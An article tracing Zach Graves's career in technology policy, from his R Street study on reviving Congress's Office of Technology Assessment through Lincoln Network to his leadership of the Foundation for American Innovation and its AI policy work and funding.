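# Zach Graves's career in technology policy, from the R Street Institute to the Foundation for American Innovation

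## Early career and the technology programme at the R Street Institute

Zach Graves is an American technology policy analyst and the president and CEO of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a center-right think tank active in AI policy. Since at least 2018, much of his writing has been about where Congress gets its advice on technology and whether that advice is good enough.

Graves has a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the University of California, Davis, and a master's in aesthetics and politics from the California Institute of the Arts, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Zach Graves* (2026). His biographies give no years for either degree. He worked at America's Future Foundation, a network for young conservatives and libertarians, and at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He then became manager of new media at the Cato Institute,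 a libertarian think tank in Washington. This was a communications job in which he oversaw Cato's social media, courted bloggers, handled online advertising and helped edit the Cato@Liberty blog.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, hired Graves in 2013 to do similar work. It announced the appointment on May 1 in *R Street hires Zach Graves to serve as digital marketing director* (2013). The post was new and covered online marketing, social media and outreach to bloggers. According to Graves's author note in *Bring in the Nerds*, by Graves and Kosar (2018), he arrived in April.

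His move from marketing to policy is harder to date. The R Street Institute's undated biography, *Zach Graves*, lists him as founder and former director of the technology and innovation department but gives no founding year. By January 2018 he was director of technology and innovation policy. He oversaw the programme's scholars and coordinated work on intellectual property, cybersecurity, telecommunications, privacy, the sharing economy and emerging technologies. AI was one of several subjects the programme covered. Appendices to a privacy filing by the R Street Institute include a March 2018 study of encryption policy by Charles Duan and colleagues, and comments by Caleb Watney on what algorithmic decision tools and AI mean for consumers.

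Graves's papers from that year took a free-market line, with some attention to how law shapes an industry. *Beyond Legal Operation* (March 2018), by Graves, Rizer and Kane, looked at ridesharing after companies such as Uber and Lyft had won the right to operate in all 50 states. According to R Street's summary, *Paving the way for continued innovation in ridesharing*, the three argued that the new rules had frozen the existing business model, leaving the companies less room to try something new. But the paper that set the course of Graves's later career was about Congress and an agency that had closed more than 22 years earlier.

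### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because many members distrusted what the executive branch told them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The law told the new office to provide early indications of technologies' likely good and bad effects. This is the core of technology assessment, the systematic study of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy choices it raises.

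Graves and Kosar drew on Adam Keiper's *Science and Congress*, a long history of OTA in The New Atlantis, which describes how the agency worked. A committee chairman who wanted a study needed the consent of the committee's senior minority member. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, then had to approve the request. A small team of staff did most of the research and writing, with help from advisory panels, workshops and outside reviewers. OTA consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. Reports typically took 18 to 24 months, and each project cost around half a million dollars. The reports set out several options and never made a single recommendation, because OTA had to keep both parties on its board satisfied.

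In its 1983 polygraph study, for example, OTA reviewed existing research rather than running its own experiments, and found no scientific basis for using lie detectors to screen employees. In 1988 Congress passed a law that strictly limited employers' use of them. Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other products, most of them uncontroversial.

Two episodes hurt OTA's standing with Republicans. In 1977 a Republican member quit its board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy, the chairman, had made OTA a "one-man operation". The second episode, over missile defence, began in April 1984, when OTA published a background paper by a contract physicist who judged that President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space had only a remote chance of working as hoped. The paper had not gone through the usual advisory panels. Two fuller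 reports followed, and the later one, in 1988, was again pessimistic. Graves and Kosar noted that the technology of the 1980s did prove inadequate, but many conservatives had already dismissed the agency as partisan.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a platform that included cuts to Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the smallest of the agencies that support Congress, and because it worked mainly for committee chairmen, few junior members had any tie to it. Closing it would save about $22 million a year and let the leadership say it had abolished an entire agency.

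OTA came close to surviving. In June 1995 the House voted 228 to 201 for a plan by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, to cut OTA's budget to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' research requests. The House then rejected the amended funding proposal, 213 to 214. Democrats said the leadership had closed the vote while two of their members were still trying to take part. Leaders agreed to scrap the result, and the proposal passed the next day, 220 to 204. These figures come from the American Institute of Physics's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). (CRS later wrote that Houghton's amendment failed, but the House did adopt it; the final law left it out.) On July 20 the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an attempt to save OTA, and negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close it, according to *House,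 Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) by COSSA, a social science association. OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

Congress never repealed the law that created it, a detail on which much of Graves's argument would depend.

### *Bring in the Nerds*

Graves's co-author, Kevin Kosar, had worked for 11 years at CRS, one of the support agencies, according to Roll Call's *Group Strives to Make Congress Great Again* (2017). He joined R Street in October 2014 and by 2018 was its vice president of policy. With Lee Drutman of New America, a more liberal think tank, Kosar had founded the Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group, which brought congressional staff together to discuss how Congress could work better. The group focused on congressional capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money and procedures Congress has for doing its job. Kosar also set up the group's website, LegBranch.org.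 Graves wrote for the site too, and Claremont McKenna College highlighted his post on the 2020 CRS history of OTA.

The two men's study, *Bring in the Nerds: Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment*, came out on January 24, 2018. The National Security Institute at George Mason University, where Graves is a fellow, lists it under 2017, but the study and R Street's press release are both dated 2018. The title comes from a remark by Representative Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican, who said at a 2011 committee session on an online piracy bill that Congress was about to reconfigure the internet "without bringing in the nerds".

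That bill was one of three cases Graves and Kosar opened with. They wrote that its sponsors had not understood how it would affect internet security. It collapsed after a public backlash. The second case was a 2016 proposal by Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein to address police complaints about encryption. Security experts attacked the proposal as technically illiterate. The third was self-driving cars, where Graves and Kosar feared that alarm over lost jobs or freak accidents would lead legislators to write bad rules. All three cases reflect R Street's politics, since Graves and Kosar worried most about ignorant regulation and presented expertise as a protection against panic.

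They argue that Congress knows so little partly because few members have a background in science or technology, and party leaders give little weight to expertise when they assign committee seats. Members therefore rely on staff, but roughly 40 percent of Capitol Hill staff were under 24, turnover was high, and half of all congressional staff worked outside Washington, mostly on constituents' problems. The support agencies had shrunk too. CRS had 22 percent fewer staff than in the late 1970s, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had lost 40 percent.

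According to Graves and Kosar, advice from executive agencies, companies and advocacy groups fills the gap. They accepted outside advice in principle, and cited the economist Friedrich Hayek on how knowledge is spread among many people. But they argued that Congress could not tell good advice from self-serving advice, and could not hold an agency to account for technical programmes if it had to rely on that same agency to explain them.

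The staff numbers show that Congress has fewer people to do its work, but they are weaker evidence on whether more expertise would have changed the outcomes in the three cases. The piracy bill and the encryption proposal both failed without OTA's help, after outside experts had objected. This could suggest that the existing system, though messy, works tolerably well. Graves and Kosar would presumably answer that it worked late and by luck, but they did not examine a case in which Congress passed a bad technology law that an OTA report would have stopped.

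### Conservative objections and the authors' replies

Most Republicans in Congress had shown no interest in bringing OTA back. In 2017 a House amendment by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, to restore its funding had failed by 45 votes, mostly along party lines. Graves and Kosar gave nearly a third of the study to answering objections from the right.

They had an easy case on cost. OTA's last full budget was $22 million, or about $35 million in 2017 money, compared with $106 million for CRS and $555 million for GAO. Takano had asked for only $2.5 million to start. They added that OTA had paid for itself, since its advice on a Social Security Administration computer purchase had saved $368 million. This probably gives OTA too much credit, because GAO had flagged problems with the purchase first, as Keiper recounts in The New Atlantis. Still, even a small share of that sum would cover several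 years of OTA's budget.

Graves and Kosar had to do more to answer the charge of left-wing bias. They conceded that OTA had earned some of the criticism in its early years, when Democrats controlled Congress and Kennedy shaped the agenda. They said this changed in 1979, when the physicist John Gibbons took over, fired 15 percent of the staff and made neutrality a rule. Keiper gives more of the credit to Gibbons's predecessor, Russell Peterson, who stopped board members from placing their own aides in the agency. As evidence of the office's later standing, Graves and Kosar cited the 48 House Republicans who broke with their leaders to defend it in 1995. They also found a flaw in the statute, which has the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate choose all the board's congressional members, including those from the minority party. Because a majority could pick the other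 side's mavericks, Graves and Kosar proposed letting minority leaders choose their own members.

A related worry was that reviving OTA would be an embarrassing admission that the class of 1994 had made a mistake. The authors replied that fewer than one in five of the members who served in 1995 were still in Congress, and that hardly any voters had heard of the agency.

The harder question for free-market readers was whether an office that studies technology for legislators would encourage them to legislate. Graves and Kosar called this a reasonable concern. They compared OTA with the Federal Robotics Commission that the law professor Ryan Calo had proposed in 2014, which critics on the right feared would grow into a regulator. They pointed out that OTA sat inside Congress, had no power to make rules, and covered so many fields that no single industry was likely to capture it. It could also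 persuade Congress not to act. They conceded that it would sometimes lead members to conclusions that free-market scholars dislike, but regarded this as part of democracy. Nobody had measured whether OTA led to more or less legislation overall, and doing so would be difficult because a report that persuades Congress not to legislate produces no law to count.

Then there was duplication, the main argument in 1995. Graves and Kosar answered it agency by agency:

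- The Congressional Budget Office employs economists and budget analysts, and does not work on science policy.
- CRS writes summaries and answers requests, and its few technology specialists have no time for long studies. It also rarely brings outsiders into its reports.
- GAO is first of all an auditor. It had a technology assessment unit, but a very small one.
- The National Academies, a private body of eminent scientists, do produce long expert reports, but Congress assigns little of their work, and they prize their distance from politics.

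The description of GAO was fair at the time. By the Congressional Research Service's count, GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, or less than one a year. But the unit's small size was also a reason to enlarge it, and the study did not seriously compare doing so with reviving OTA. *A New Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical post published in December 2019 on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argued that modest changes to what Congress already had would be enough. It said a revived OTA would use up money and political capital and distract Congress from the quality of regulation itself.

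Graves and Kosar barely addressed the common complaint that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, had said that its reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Agency veterans replied that they worked on recurring, long-term problems. That defence may hold for drug prices or nuclear waste, but it is weaker for software.

### From revival to a request for a study

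In the study, Graves and Kosar recommended that Congress revive OTA by funding it in the next legislative branch spending bill, which was possible because the 1972 law remained in force. If members wanted a say in the research agenda, the bill could include instructions about the first board and director. The money could come from elsewhere in the budget. Graves and Kosar also considered giving the job to the National Academies, but thought this would require rewriting the Academies' charter, which would be difficult in a polarised Congress.

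Within three months Graves was asking for less, when he testified on April 17, 2018 before the House subcommittee that controls the legislative branch's budget. Graves (2018) repeated the case for OTA and noted that the subcommittee could fund a pilot at once, but said, "I am not calling for this to happen now." The agency had been gone for nearly 25 years, he said, and a modern version might look quite different. He asked for a study first and offered ten questions for it, including how fast reports should come out, whether staff or outside experts should lead them, how the office could avoid bias or the appearance of it, and whether it should stand alone, sit inside the Library of Congress, or be a larger version of GAO's unit. *Bring in the Nerds* had covered several of these points thinly, including speed and the GAO alternative. Graves gave his own answers in a Harvard Ash Center paper,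 *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, in January 2020, and he was still writing about OTA in October 2026.

Graves had named three outside organisations that could carry out the study, including the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises governments on management. In 2018 Congress told the Congressional Research Service to hire the academy to examine whether the legislative branch needed a separate body for science and technology advice. Graves was one of several people pressing for something of the kind, and there is no record of how much his testimony influenced the decision.

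## Head of policy at Lincoln Network

The National Academy of Public Administration delivered its study in October 2019. By then Graves had moved from R Street to Lincoln Network, a non-profit that linked technologists in Silicon Valley with policymakers.

Aaron Ginn, Chris Abrams and Garrett Johnson had started the group as Lincoln Labs. Their *Republican Reboot* gives the year as 2013, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *About us* gives 2014. Ginn and Johnson were veterans of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Conservatives Survive in Silicon Valley*. They wanted to build a community for the few tech workers on the right, whom they called "conservatarians". The group favoured small government, worried about surveillance by the National Security Agency and mostly avoided social issues, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley's conservatives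 try to up their game* (2014). It ran hackathons and a conference called Reboot. By January 2020 it was also holding quarterly invitation-only gatherings in Menlo Park, The Washington Times (2020) reported.

Graves joined Lincoln Network in 2018. He was still at R Street when he testified to Congress on April 17, but by October LegBranch's *ICYMI* (2018) called him Lincoln Network's head of policy. His South by Southwest speaker biography describes the job as bridging "the gap between Silicon Valley and DC". Much of his work was still about Congress. In March 2019, for example, Lincoln Network and the advocacy group Demand Progress organised a bipartisan letter on Congress's own budget, *Re: FY 2020 302(b) Allocation for the Legislative Branch*.

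While in this job, he also held part-time posts as a 2019 Technology and Democracy Fellow at Harvard's Ash Center, which studies democratic governance; a visiting fellow at the National Security Institute; and a fellow at the Internet Law and Policy Foundry. He stayed on at R Street as an associate fellow, and in September 2018 it published his next study of OTA, *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress*. R Street's summary lists "artificial intelligence regulation" among the hard problems facing Congress, along with election hacking and gene editing.

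### The Ash Center paper

Graves and Daniel Schuman of Demand Progress wrote *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, an Ash Center paper dated January 31, 2020. Schuman had been a legislative attorney at CRS, and he and Graves had already founded the Congressional Data Coalition.

They traced Congress's lack of expertise to wider cuts made at the same time as OTA's closure. House committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,306 two years later. The House Science Committee shrank from 92 staff in 1994 to 51 in 2016, while the staff of House party leaders more than doubled. Meanwhile, letters and emails to Congress rose from about 106 million in 2000 to 200 million in 2004.

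Graves and Schuman argued that lobbyists and think tanks had filled the space, and that established companies could use their political power to hold back newcomers. *Bring in the Nerds*, by contrast, treated ignorant regulation as the main danger. Graves and Schuman also rejected the view that Congress hardly matters because private companies drive innovation. They noted that federal grants had supported the research behind Google's search algorithm, and that the federal government was spending nearly $150 billion a year on research and development.

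In an interview about the paper, *Convincing Congress to Remove its Tech Policy Blinders*, by Harsha, Graves played down the embarrassing questions that members ask at hearings. He did not expect legislators to be experts on quantum computing, but he thought they needed staff who could keep the ignorance shown at hearings from shaping laws.

The paper compares four options: do nothing, make GAO the replacement for OTA, revive OTA in a modern form, or do some of both. The House had put $6 million into a spending bill to restart OTA, and a bipartisan House committee on modernising Congress had unanimously backed a revival. The Senate preferred to expand GAO's work, as did the National Academy of Public Administration, which also favoured a new science adviser for Congress. Graves and Schuman complained that the academy had presumed GAO would take the main role and had not addressed how to allocate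 resources.

Graves and Schuman chose the mixed option. GAO would assess federal programmes and spending, which is close to its ordinary audit work. A small new body, the Technology Assessment Service, would advise on emerging technologies and the regulation of private companies. They doubted that an audit agency with a "just the facts" culture could handle questions of value, such as the ethics of gene editing. The weak point is the division of work between the two bodies, because some subjects fall under both. Facial recognition, for instance, is a private product that federal agencies also buy. Graves and Schuman left such cases to the heads of the two bodies.

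They proposed the following design for the new service:

- **Governance.** Graves and Schuman feared that in a polarised Congress a board like OTA's would stall reports or censor them, so they wanted it to become more of an advisory body. The director would choose the studies, and only impeachment or a joint resolution of both chambers could remove the director. The board would have 12 voting members, as before, but six seats would go automatically to the senior member from each party on three committees that deal with technology. In each chamber, the leaders of the two parties would have to agree on who filled the remaining seats.
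- **Requests.** OTA had worked mainly for committee chairmen. Under the new rules ordinary members could ask for short reports, and a request for a long study signed by perhaps 10 percent of a chamber could rank with one from a committee or subcommittee leader.
- **Speed.** The service would spend part of its time on shorter, faster work than OTA's, but the paper sets no deadlines. Graves and Schuman warned that reports that were too short would duplicate those of CRS and lose their authority.
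- **Staff and budget.** They gave no figures for either. Their yardstick was OTA at its peak, when it had around 140 full-time employees. They suggested that the service might accept gifts from charitable foundations, but not from companies.

Graves and Schuman acknowledged that the plan for the board carries a political risk. Members of Congress with less control over an office have less reason to defend it, and OTA's strongest Republican supporters had sat on its board.

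To reassure conservatives, Graves and Schuman also wanted the law to include a duty to "identify light-touch policy approaches and explore market-based solutions". They had some grounds for this, since an internal OTA review in 1993 had found that the office's policy options may have leaned towards federal intervention. But the duty would have favoured the opposite approach, and Democrats could fairly have called it biased too.

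Graves and Schuman argued that the service would pay for itself if it added about 0.0002 percent to GDP. One slightly better law might add that much, but the calculation does not show that a report would lead to such a law, and they themselves called a new office "necessary but not sufficient". Committees had become weaker since 1995 and party leaders made more of the decisions, so fewer people in Congress could use a long technical study.

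The paper barely mentions AI. Graves and Schuman name it once, along with quantum computing, as a topic on which Congress might want a regularly updated report instead of a single study. It comes up again only in a quotation about the military research behind Apple's Siri.

### What Congress did instead

Congress followed the Senate's approach and built up GAO, which had been doing technology assessments since 2002, starting with a $500,000 pilot. Outside evaluators praised the pilot's first report, on biometrics for border security, but warned that an audit agency had the wrong culture for this kind of work. In January 2019, after Senate appropriators asked for an expansion, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff.

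Graves gave his view of the team to House appropriators on March 4, 2020, less than two weeks after he and Schuman were due to present their paper at a congressional lunch briefing. In *Testimony of Zach Graves to the U.S. House of Representatives* (2020), he noted that the team had grown to more than 80 people and had thoroughly reviewed its methods, but said it still had a long way to go. He asked for three changes:

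- GAO should look at ways to take requests from ordinary members.
- It should report on how it could bring in outside scientists for temporary projects, as the defence research agency DARPA does.
- Congress should consider giving the team more independence, perhaps with its own line in the budget.

He also urged the subcommittee, which controlled the funding, to support GAO's request for more money. He argued for improving what already existed and did not ask for the Technology Assessment Service. In the Ash Center paper, he and Schuman had called relying on GAO the more conservative option and a second office the riskier one with the larger potential benefit.

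The team grew to 129 staff by July 2022, according to GAO (2022), and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025. That is more than OTA had, but the comparison overstates GAO's capacity for technology assessment, which received a little less than half of the team's resources when Graves and Schuman wrote. The team published 32 assessments between 2019 and early 2025, while OTA had produced 50 major reports in a single year, by Senator Harry Reid's count in 1995.

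Some of the changes resemble what Graves had asked for. GAO now assigns senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who do not lead committees, produces two-page briefings in three months, and can answer some questions within 24 hours. By its own assessment, GAO has "substantially closed" the gaps the National Academy of Public Administration found.

The team also published a report on machine learning in drug development in December 2019, a month before the Ash Center paper, and two assessments of generative AI in 2024.

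### The Polaris Council

In October 2020 GAO set up the Polaris Council, a group of outside experts who advise the team on emerging technologies and how to study them. GAO listed Graves as a member in March 2025, along with university scientists, heads of scientific societies and people from other think tanks. At that time the council met three times a year.

Mariam Baksh criticised the arrangement in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, in 2023. She pointed out that one member ran a think tank whose donors included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, another worked at a research centre owned by IBM, a large government contractor, and a third came from an organisation founded by Google's former chief executive. The council's deliberations were not public, and the freedom of information law does not apply to GAO. In her view, GAO was starting to look like "another compromised think tank".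 A GAO spokesman replied that the council was strictly advisory and did not influence the policy options in reports, and that only six of its 29 members came from the private sector.

Graves called the article a "conspiracy theory". He said that GAO's assessments dealt with hard science and had "very little to do with things big tech cares about". The list of topics mostly supported him at the time, since it included fusion energy and regenerative medicine. His point weakened in 2024, when GAO turned to generative AI, which matters greatly to the largest technology companies. Baksh did not show that a council member had changed a finding, but Graves did not address her stronger point, about secrecy, in his reply.

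### The 2020 essay and the appropriations letter

On the day of his March 2020 testimony, The American Mind, a conservative magazine, published Graves's essay on the right's dispute over technology, *A New Tech Agenda Requires Expertise and Realism* (2020). In *For Real American Greatness, A Tech New Deal* (2019), editors of several conservative publications had argued that the old elites could not secure the common good in the digital age and called for a "tech new deal". Graves agreed that the right needed new ideas, but criticised both sides of the dispute.

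The libertarian camp followed what Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, calls permissionless innovation. On this view, inventors should generally be free to experiment, and government should deal with harms after they occur. The rival precautionary principle requires inventors to show beforehand that a technology is safe. Graves leaned towards Thierer, because slowing innovation makes future generations poorer. But he thought that many of Thierer's followers ignored real harms and had forgotten how much government money went into creating Silicon Valley. He wrote that many libertarians would oppose setting up DARPA or the Apollo programme if there were another Sputnik.

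He was harsher about think tanks. He accused them of writing long papers that few people read and of focusing on issues that large companies would pay them to work on. "Think tanks have a reputation problem, and they've earned it," he wrote. He did not discuss Lincoln Network's own funding, which included corporate donations, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups.

Graves thought critics of the technology companies were angry but had no workable programme. He argued that repealing Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, would not fix political bias, and that breaking up the largest companies would help China. He wanted these critics to build expertise first and then promote competition, for example by making it easier for people to move their data between services. The essay is more specific about what conservatives should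 avoid than about how to handle the harms Graves accepted as real. He mentions facial recognition and gene editing, but not AI as such.

The National Security Institute also credits Graves with *Further Improving the House Committee on Appropriations* (2020), an October 7 letter to three House Democrats who had published their own plans for the committee. The letter does not discuss AI, and Graves's name is not on it. Lincoln Network signed it with 13 other organisations and three individuals, and Schuman was the contact. The signatories wanted an extra aide for every committee member, and public access to spending tables in spreadsheet form and to the text of amendments as members offered them. They also called for an immediate 10 percent increase in Congress's own budget, writing that House committees were spending 25 percent less than in 2010.

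Graves was still head of policy in April 2021, with Johnson as executive director. According to InfluenceWatch, Lincoln Network had joined another bipartisan coalition that February to ask Congress for more money for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The coalition wanted the agency to hire engineers, technologists and economists.

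## Executive director: from Lincoln Network to FAI

Garrett Johnson announced on December 12, 2021 that Graves would succeed him as executive director at the start of 2022. In Lincoln Network's *A Letter from Lincoln's Founders Announcing the New Leadership Team* (2021), Johnson explained that he and Aaron Ginn were starting a technology company. Both would sit on Lincoln's board, with Johnson as chairman. He named online speech, China and the blockchain-based services known as Web3 among the issues Graves would face, but did not mention AI.

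Congress remained a large part of the work. In March 2022, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation*, Hewlett awarded Lincoln Network $300,000 over two years for research on congressional capacity, especially scientific and technical expertise in committees and support agencies.

Graves also sits on the board of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, according to its page *Zachary Graves*. A Tech Policy Press biography from his Lincoln Network period already lists the seat, and the National Security Institute now gives his role on the board as treasurer. His Foundation for American Innovation profile also lists him as a member of Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Task Force.

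### The new name

Lincoln Network became the Foundation for American Innovation on April 25, 2023. Graves and Johnson (2023) explained each word of the new name in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*. "Network" had suited a group that held events for people from Silicon Valley and Washington, but the staff now also did policy research and built software, including an app that helps parents find schools, so they thought "Foundation" fit better. "American" expressed optimism about the country at a time of "rising digital authoritarianism abroad", and "Innovation" covered policy and government as well as technology.

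FAI's *About* page now calls this a refounding. That is a strong word, since Graves and Johnson wrote at the time that the mission would continue, and both kept their posts. They listed the main research subjects as government modernisation, research and development, and competition with China. AI was again missing from the list, although Graves had already hired someone to work on it.

Three new board members joined in May, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI Welcomes Kmele Foster, Michael Kratsios, and Tamara Winter to Board* (2023). Kratsios, a former chief technology officer of the US government, was then a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. He later became the White House's science and technology director.

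### AI as a tool for Congress

Graves first took up generative AI as a possible remedy for Congress's lack of staff. *Bots in Congress* (Schuman, Harris and Graves, 2023) appeared on February 8, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Marci Harris runs the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that works on modernising legislatures. *Bots in Congress* also considered how AI might affect lobbying and constituent communication, and advised Congress to test the tools deliberately and learn from the results. Graves argued in Lincoln Network's *Quarterly Activities Update Q1 2023* (2023) that Congress was short of money and that AI could free resources for more important work. He discussed the same questions on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Of Legislators and Large Language Models*.

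AI can help a congressional office answer its mail, but the benefit is less certain because AI also makes mail easier to write. In 2020, Graves and Schuman described the growing volume of letters and emails as a burden on Congress.

In March 2023 Graves recommended to House appropriators that the House set up an AI working group. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023) that the appropriators' draft spending report supported one. He presented this as a success for FAI, but others may have asked for the same thing. That spring FAI, POPVOX Foundation and Demand Progress held briefings on AI for congressional staff.

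### The case against soft law

Graves set out his wider view in *The Governance of American Innovation*, a paper published in June 2023 by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued mainly against Adam Thierer, whose "permissionless innovation" he had leaned towards in his 2020 essay. Thierer now argued that Congress had largely given up making technology policy, perhaps for good, and that "soft law" should fill the gap. By this he meant informal arrangements such as industry codes of conduct, technical standards, private certification and agency guidance.

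Graves agreed that these could be useful but thought them insufficient. Officials can use informal guidance to pressure companies in ways the law does not allow. Trade associations and standards bodies often work with little transparency, so the companies that can afford to take part may shape the rules to disadvantage smaller rivals. He also thought Thierer too relaxed about weak institutions, because a weak legislature tends to overreact in a crisis. His examples were the expansion of surveillance after the September 11 attacks, the attempts to weaken encryption that nearly succeeded after the 2015 San Bernardino attack, and a 1996 law meant to restrict speech on the internet during a panic over obscenity.

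He added that only Congress can do certain things, such as override conflicting state laws, fund science agencies and update old statutes. He pointed to the CHIPS and Science Act, which directed $280 billion to research and advanced manufacturing, as evidence that Congress could still act.

He again blamed much of its decline on the shift of power from committees to party leaders, whose staff more than tripled in each chamber between 1977 and 2020. He was gentler on individual members than in *Bring in the Nerds*. The press mocked Senator Orrin Hatch for asking Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money, but Graves thought Hatch was making a point about privacy and free services.

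Graves began the paper with a Congress that could not keep up with technology, yet he also defended its slowness as part of the constitutional design and said that inaction may only reflect a lack of consensus. He left this tension unresolved and gave no test for telling healthy delay from failure, the distinction readers most need when a technology is moving fast.

Graves mentioned AI only in passing. He noted fears that it, like synthetic biology and climate change, could threaten humanity's survival, but did not say how likely he thought this was. He also cited Google's decision to hold back its AI chatbot as an example of a large company withholding an invention that might hurt its existing business.

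### The Senate forum on AI and copyright

On November 29, 2023, Graves took part in one of the AI Insight Forums that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held with three other senators. The forum covered transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. *Statement of Zachary Graves* focuses on copyright. A central dispute was whether fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, lets AI developers train models on copyrighted works without permission.

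He compared AI to earlier technologies, such as streaming, digitised books and search engines, that had also alarmed the content industries. Each dispute had ended, "more or less", in a balance between owners and consumers. He argued that existing law could therefore handle many of the issues, and the courts were already hearing cases. If Congress did legislate, he argued, it should put the constitutional purpose of promoting science and the arts above the interests of any group of rightsholders.

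The comparison helps his case less than he suggested, because a search engine sends readers to a work, while a model trained on that work may produce a substitute for it. Graves listed the effect on the content industry and its workers among the open questions but proposed nothing for them.

On AI in general, he warned that "overly risk-averse regulatory intervention" could block useful applications and weaken the United States against its rivals. He wanted narrow measures in areas policymakers already understood well. The rest of his advice came from his work on Congress: more committee staff, more money for CRS and GAO, simpler contracts with the National Academies, and AI expertise in the Copyright Office. He described GAO as taking over OTA's mission, though in 2020 he and Schuman had wanted a separate body for much of that work.

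He returned to copyright on FAI's podcast, The Dynamist, in *OpenAI Gets Sued w/Matthew Sag & Zach Graves*, an episode about the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It came out on January 23, 2024, according to ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of zach graves*. His next House testimony, on April 17, was about regulation in general. Graves (2024) suggested a congressional task force on regulation and a GAO team to keep Congress informed about what agencies were doing.

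### Building an AI team

Other people did FAI's more detailed work on AI. In early 2023, Graves hired Samuel Hammond as senior economist from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he had been director of social policy. Within months, Hammond and FAI's Jon Askonas published "Common Sense on AI" in the journal American Affairs, where they looked for a middle course between panic about superintelligence and a refusal to regulate. Hammond also told the Commerce Department that the government should reserve its strictest rules for the most powerful systems, especially those not yet built. In *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* (2024), Graves credited Hammond with strengthening a team that had taken "a leading role in shaping the future of AI".

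Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, was a non-resident senior fellow at FAI in early 2025. He then became senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the Federalist Society's *Dean W. Ball* (2025), and returned to FAI as a senior fellow in the third quarter. Kratsios, by then a former FAI board member, directed that White House office. Graves wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2025* (2025) that he had led a coalition letter urging the Senate to confirm Kratsios.

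These connections gave FAI unusually good access when the administration wrote its AI Action Plan, released in July 2025. In his third-quarter letter on FAI's website, Graves cites Hammond's view that the plan reflected several of the team's recommendations, including stronger export controls on advanced chips, faster permits for data centres, and closer oversight of frontier AI companies to avoid the worst outcomes. Many other groups also sent advice, so the overlap is weak evidence of FAI's influence on the plan.

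By the end of 2025 FAI had a director of AI policy, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, and much of its other work also involved AI. Staff wrote about electricity for data centres, the effects of AI on jobs, and how schools should respond to AI. In his 2025 letters, Graves mostly reported what colleagues had done and wrote little about how he thought the government should regulate frontier AI.

### The Conservative AI Policy Fellowship

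FAI already had a year-long fellowship called Policy Hackers, which taught technology workers about public policy. In 2025 it started the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which teaches conservative policy professionals in Washington about AI. The fellowship is part-time so that they can keep their jobs.

The first round ran for six weeks that summer with 20 fellows from think tanks, government, industry and universities, according to Graves's second-quarter letter on FAI's website. The program included seminars, simulations and a weekend retreat. The subjects ranged from energy and national security to AI's effects on society and "compute governance", the use of computing power as a way to oversee AI. FAI lengthened the second round to eight weeks and drew its fellows from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry.

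Graves wrote that the fellowship was helping to prepare the American right for "the challenges and opportunities of the AI era". Two of the 20 fellows in the first group went on to AI jobs at the White House. That is a high share, but FAI had chosen professionals already working in policy, and some might have got such jobs anyway.

The fellowship follows from Graves's old complaint that the people who advise politicians know too little about technology. Unlike OTA, which had to satisfy both parties before it could begin a study, FAI recruits from one side and hopes to shape what that side thinks.

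### Growth and a new title

Graves signed FAI's letter for the second quarter of 2025 as executive director and the next letter as president and CEO. His title therefore changed in the second half of the year, while the organisation was growing very fast.

Revenue had been just over $500,000 in the first operating year. It reached $5 million in 2024 and about $20 million in 2025, according to *FAI’s 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). The 2025 figures are preliminary and unaudited. By the end of that year, FAI had more than 30 full-time staff and 27 non-resident fellows. Its four largest programmes by funding were AI, technology and telecommunications, American governance, and energy and infrastructure.

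| Source of 2025 funding | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and non-profits | 56% | $11 million |
| Industry and venture capital | 31% | $6 million |
| Individuals | 13% | $3 million |

The amounts are calculated from the percentages and the $20 million total. By these figures, industry and venture capital alone gave more in 2025 than all of FAI's revenue in 2024. More than 150 donors contributed, with a median gift of $25,000 and an average of $145,000, so the half of donors who gave the most supplied at least nine-tenths of the money.

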